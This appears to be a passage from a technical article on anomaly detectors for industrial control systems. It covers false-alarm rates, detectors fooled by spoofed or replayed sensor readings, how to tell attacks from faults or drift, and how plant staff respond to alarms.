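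The more serious limitation is that the combined detector flagged 1.4% of normal windows, or about 20 false alarms a day if the windows do not overlap. The researchers also trained and tested the detectors on the same system, with one controller and a simulated reactor, so the results may not carry over to another plant.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are far more common in benchmarks than in working plants, and this changes what an alarm means. Let *π* be the share of windows that contain an attack, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is correct is

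*P*(attack | alarm) = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are. If a detector never misses an attack and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 99.3% of its alarms would be correct on data with SWaT's share of attacks. If only one window in a million contains an attack, the same detector would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one, so only about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct.

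The detector already catches everything, so its recall cannot improve. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% can still be useful. With one-minute windows, it would raise about 1.4 false alarms a day, which staff could probably handle if each check took a few minutes. Fifty such detectors would raise 72 a day. The ProvICS detector would raise about 7,400 a year, or about 20 a day, and staff would probably stop taking its alarms seriously at that rate.

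Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, both will flag the same normal window about once in a million windows. But a plant start-up or a new raw material may trigger both at once, so engineers should measure how often both give false alarms together on their own data.

None of these benchmark results comes from a detector running in a working plant, though some researchers have used data from real utilities. Urbina and colleagues used recorded traffic from a US water utility, and Erba and Tippenhauer note that the developers of another detector tested it on a water distribution plant in Sweden. Such tests can reveal false alarms, but they can't show whether operators would still respond after months of them.

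A plant can build its own record of a detector's performance by running the detector for several months without letting it control anything. Staff investigate each alarm and write down the cause. If there are no false alarms in 90 days, the true rate could still be as high as about one a month, at 95% confidence. To estimate recall, engineers can add artificial errors to a copy of the data, but this will not show how well the detector works against an attacker who adapts to it.

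### Which detectors withstand spoofed readings?

In their 2020 study, Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors that learn normal behaviour from data instead of from an engineer's equations. They replaced the sensor readings in recordings of attacks with false ones, as an attacker might to hide the attack. The table shows the share of attack data that each detector flagged.

| What the detector examines | Original attack data | Constant false values | Replay of all readings |
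|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of readings from one sensor | 63% | 6% | 7% |
| Learned rules that link sensors and actuators | 47% | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| Prediction errors for one sensor, with a CUSUM | 28% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Three sensors, now and 100 time steps later | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Three of the detectors missed readings that suddenly became constant, though a person looking at the screen would probably have noticed the flat line. The first detector had learned which values were typical but not how they should change. The second applied many of its rules only when something in the plant appeared to change, so constant readings broke none of those rules. The third could easily predict a constant value, so its errors were small and the CUSUM fell to zero.

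The fourth detector, developed by Chen, Poskitt and Sun, checked how the sensors related to one another and how they changed over time. Erba and Tippenhauer removed each check in turn. With only one sensor, the detector missed every spoofed attack. With three sensors but no comparison over time, a single set of constant values defeated it. Training it on normal data alone did not make it vulnerable, so its resilience came from these comparisons rather than from training on attacks.

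The detector also did well when the attacker could replay only some of the readings, flagging 96% of attack data with one sensor replayed and 77% with two. It failed when the attacker replayed all three, because the recording preserved every relationship the detector checked.

The fall in each detector's recall is better evidence than the differences between detectors, because the detectors ran on different data sets and the researchers had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions. The fourth detector also examined only three simulated sensors and flagged 4% of normal data, which would be about 3,500 false alarms a day at one reading a second.

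More recent learned detectors have not solved the problem. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, found that learned detectors on an industrial test rig missed many more attacks when the attacker adapted to the detectors, especially if the attacker knew a lot about them. The perfect detection rate in ProvICS came from attacks that followed fixed scripts, so it does not show that combining data would stop an adaptive attacker. To assess protection against adaptive attackers, engineers need to estimate the worst harm an attacker could do without being detected.

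### Is it an attack, a fault or drift?

To find the cause of an alarm, engineers need evidence from outside the readings that triggered it.

| Evidence | Points to a fault | Points to drift | Points to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sudden, perhaps after a repair or power cut | Gradual, over weeks or months | Soon after an unexpected login or program change |
| Sensors affected | One, or several with the same cable or power supply | Sensors of similar age or in similar conditions | Several whose errors together hide a change in the process |
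| Maintenance record | Similar failures in the past | Error has grown since the last calibration | Nothing that explains the change |
| Test at the probe | Probe reads wrongly | Probe reads slightly wrongly | Probe may be accurate while the screen is wrong |

No single row is decisive, because an attacker can imitate drift, and a faulty converter can make an accurate probe look wrong on the screen. The clues are more useful together.

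Suppose the oven's reported temperature no longer matches its heater power, and past experience suggests one attack for every 1,000 faults. The engineer then finds that someone changed the PLC's program an hour earlier without a work order. If this happens in half of all attacks but only 0.5% of faults, such a change is 100 times as likely under an attack. The odds of an attack rise from 1:1,000 to 1:10. A fault is still more likely, but the engineer should now call the security team before replacing the probe.

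This only works if the logs are genuine. In one ProvICS campaign, the attacker replaced the PLC's program, later restored the original and deleted the historian's records of the abnormal period. A plant should therefore keep copies of its logs and maintenance records on a system that an intruder in the control network cannot change.

Drift also means that detectors need occasional recalibration. If the software recalibrates itself, an attacker can gradually shift its baseline so that it accepts false readings. Suppose the software moves its baseline temperature 1% of the way towards the current reading every minute. If the false reading rises by 0.001 °C a minute, it never gets more than 0.1 °C above the baseline. After five days the reading is 7.2 °C too high, and the detector still classifies it as normal.

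A safer method is to recalibrate only against an independent instrument, on dates that staff choose. Because an attacker can cause an alarm or a shift in the readings, either one should prompt an inspection but never an automatic reset. Engineers should also compare each new baseline with the original, since a series of small corrections can add up to a large error.

### What should happen after an alarm?

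The quickest check is often a manual measurement. A technician can hold a portable thermometer beside the oven's probe and compare its reading with the values in the PLC and on the screen. If the thermometer and probe agree but the screen differs, the error entered between the probe and the screen. The technician should save the PLC's program and logs before resetting anything, because a reset may destroy evidence of an attack.

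Meanwhile, the controller may need a substitute for the suspect reading. Lari's forecasting method supplies one by estimating the false part of the signal and correcting the commands. So far it has done this only in simulations of mobile robots. For the oven, a model could estimate the temperature from the heater power. The estimate may be a degree or two off, but the error does not keep growing.

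Errors are a bigger problem with a tank because they accumulate. If water flows in at 10 litres a second and the model's estimate of that flow is off by 1%, the estimated volume will be off by 360 litres after an hour and 8,640 litres after a day, which is most of a 10,000-litre tank. Staff should therefore set a time limit on each substitute estimate and measure the real level before that limit is reached.

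If the process could become dangerous, it needs to go into a safe state without waiting for a diagnosis. For the oven, this means switching off the heater, but stopping a cooling pump could cause an accident. NIST's guide describes moving in stages from full automation to operation with more human involvement, and finally to manual control. Staff have to practise manual control, and they need instruments that work without the network.

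Automatic shutdowns also let an attacker stop production by triggering alarms, much like the flood of referrals in the ConfGuard study. Even without an attacker, if each of 20 daily false alarms stopped the oven for ten minutes, the plant would lose more than three hours of production a day. An unconfirmed alarm should therefore lead to a manual measurement, unless waiting for the result would be dangerous.

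In their 2025 principles, CISA and its partner agencies apply similar caution to AI in general. They ask plant owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, test models continuously and keep them under human oversight. They also ask owners to include AI systems in their incident response plans. For the oven, such a plan would specify who may disconnect the model, which thermometer to trust and how to run the oven without the model.
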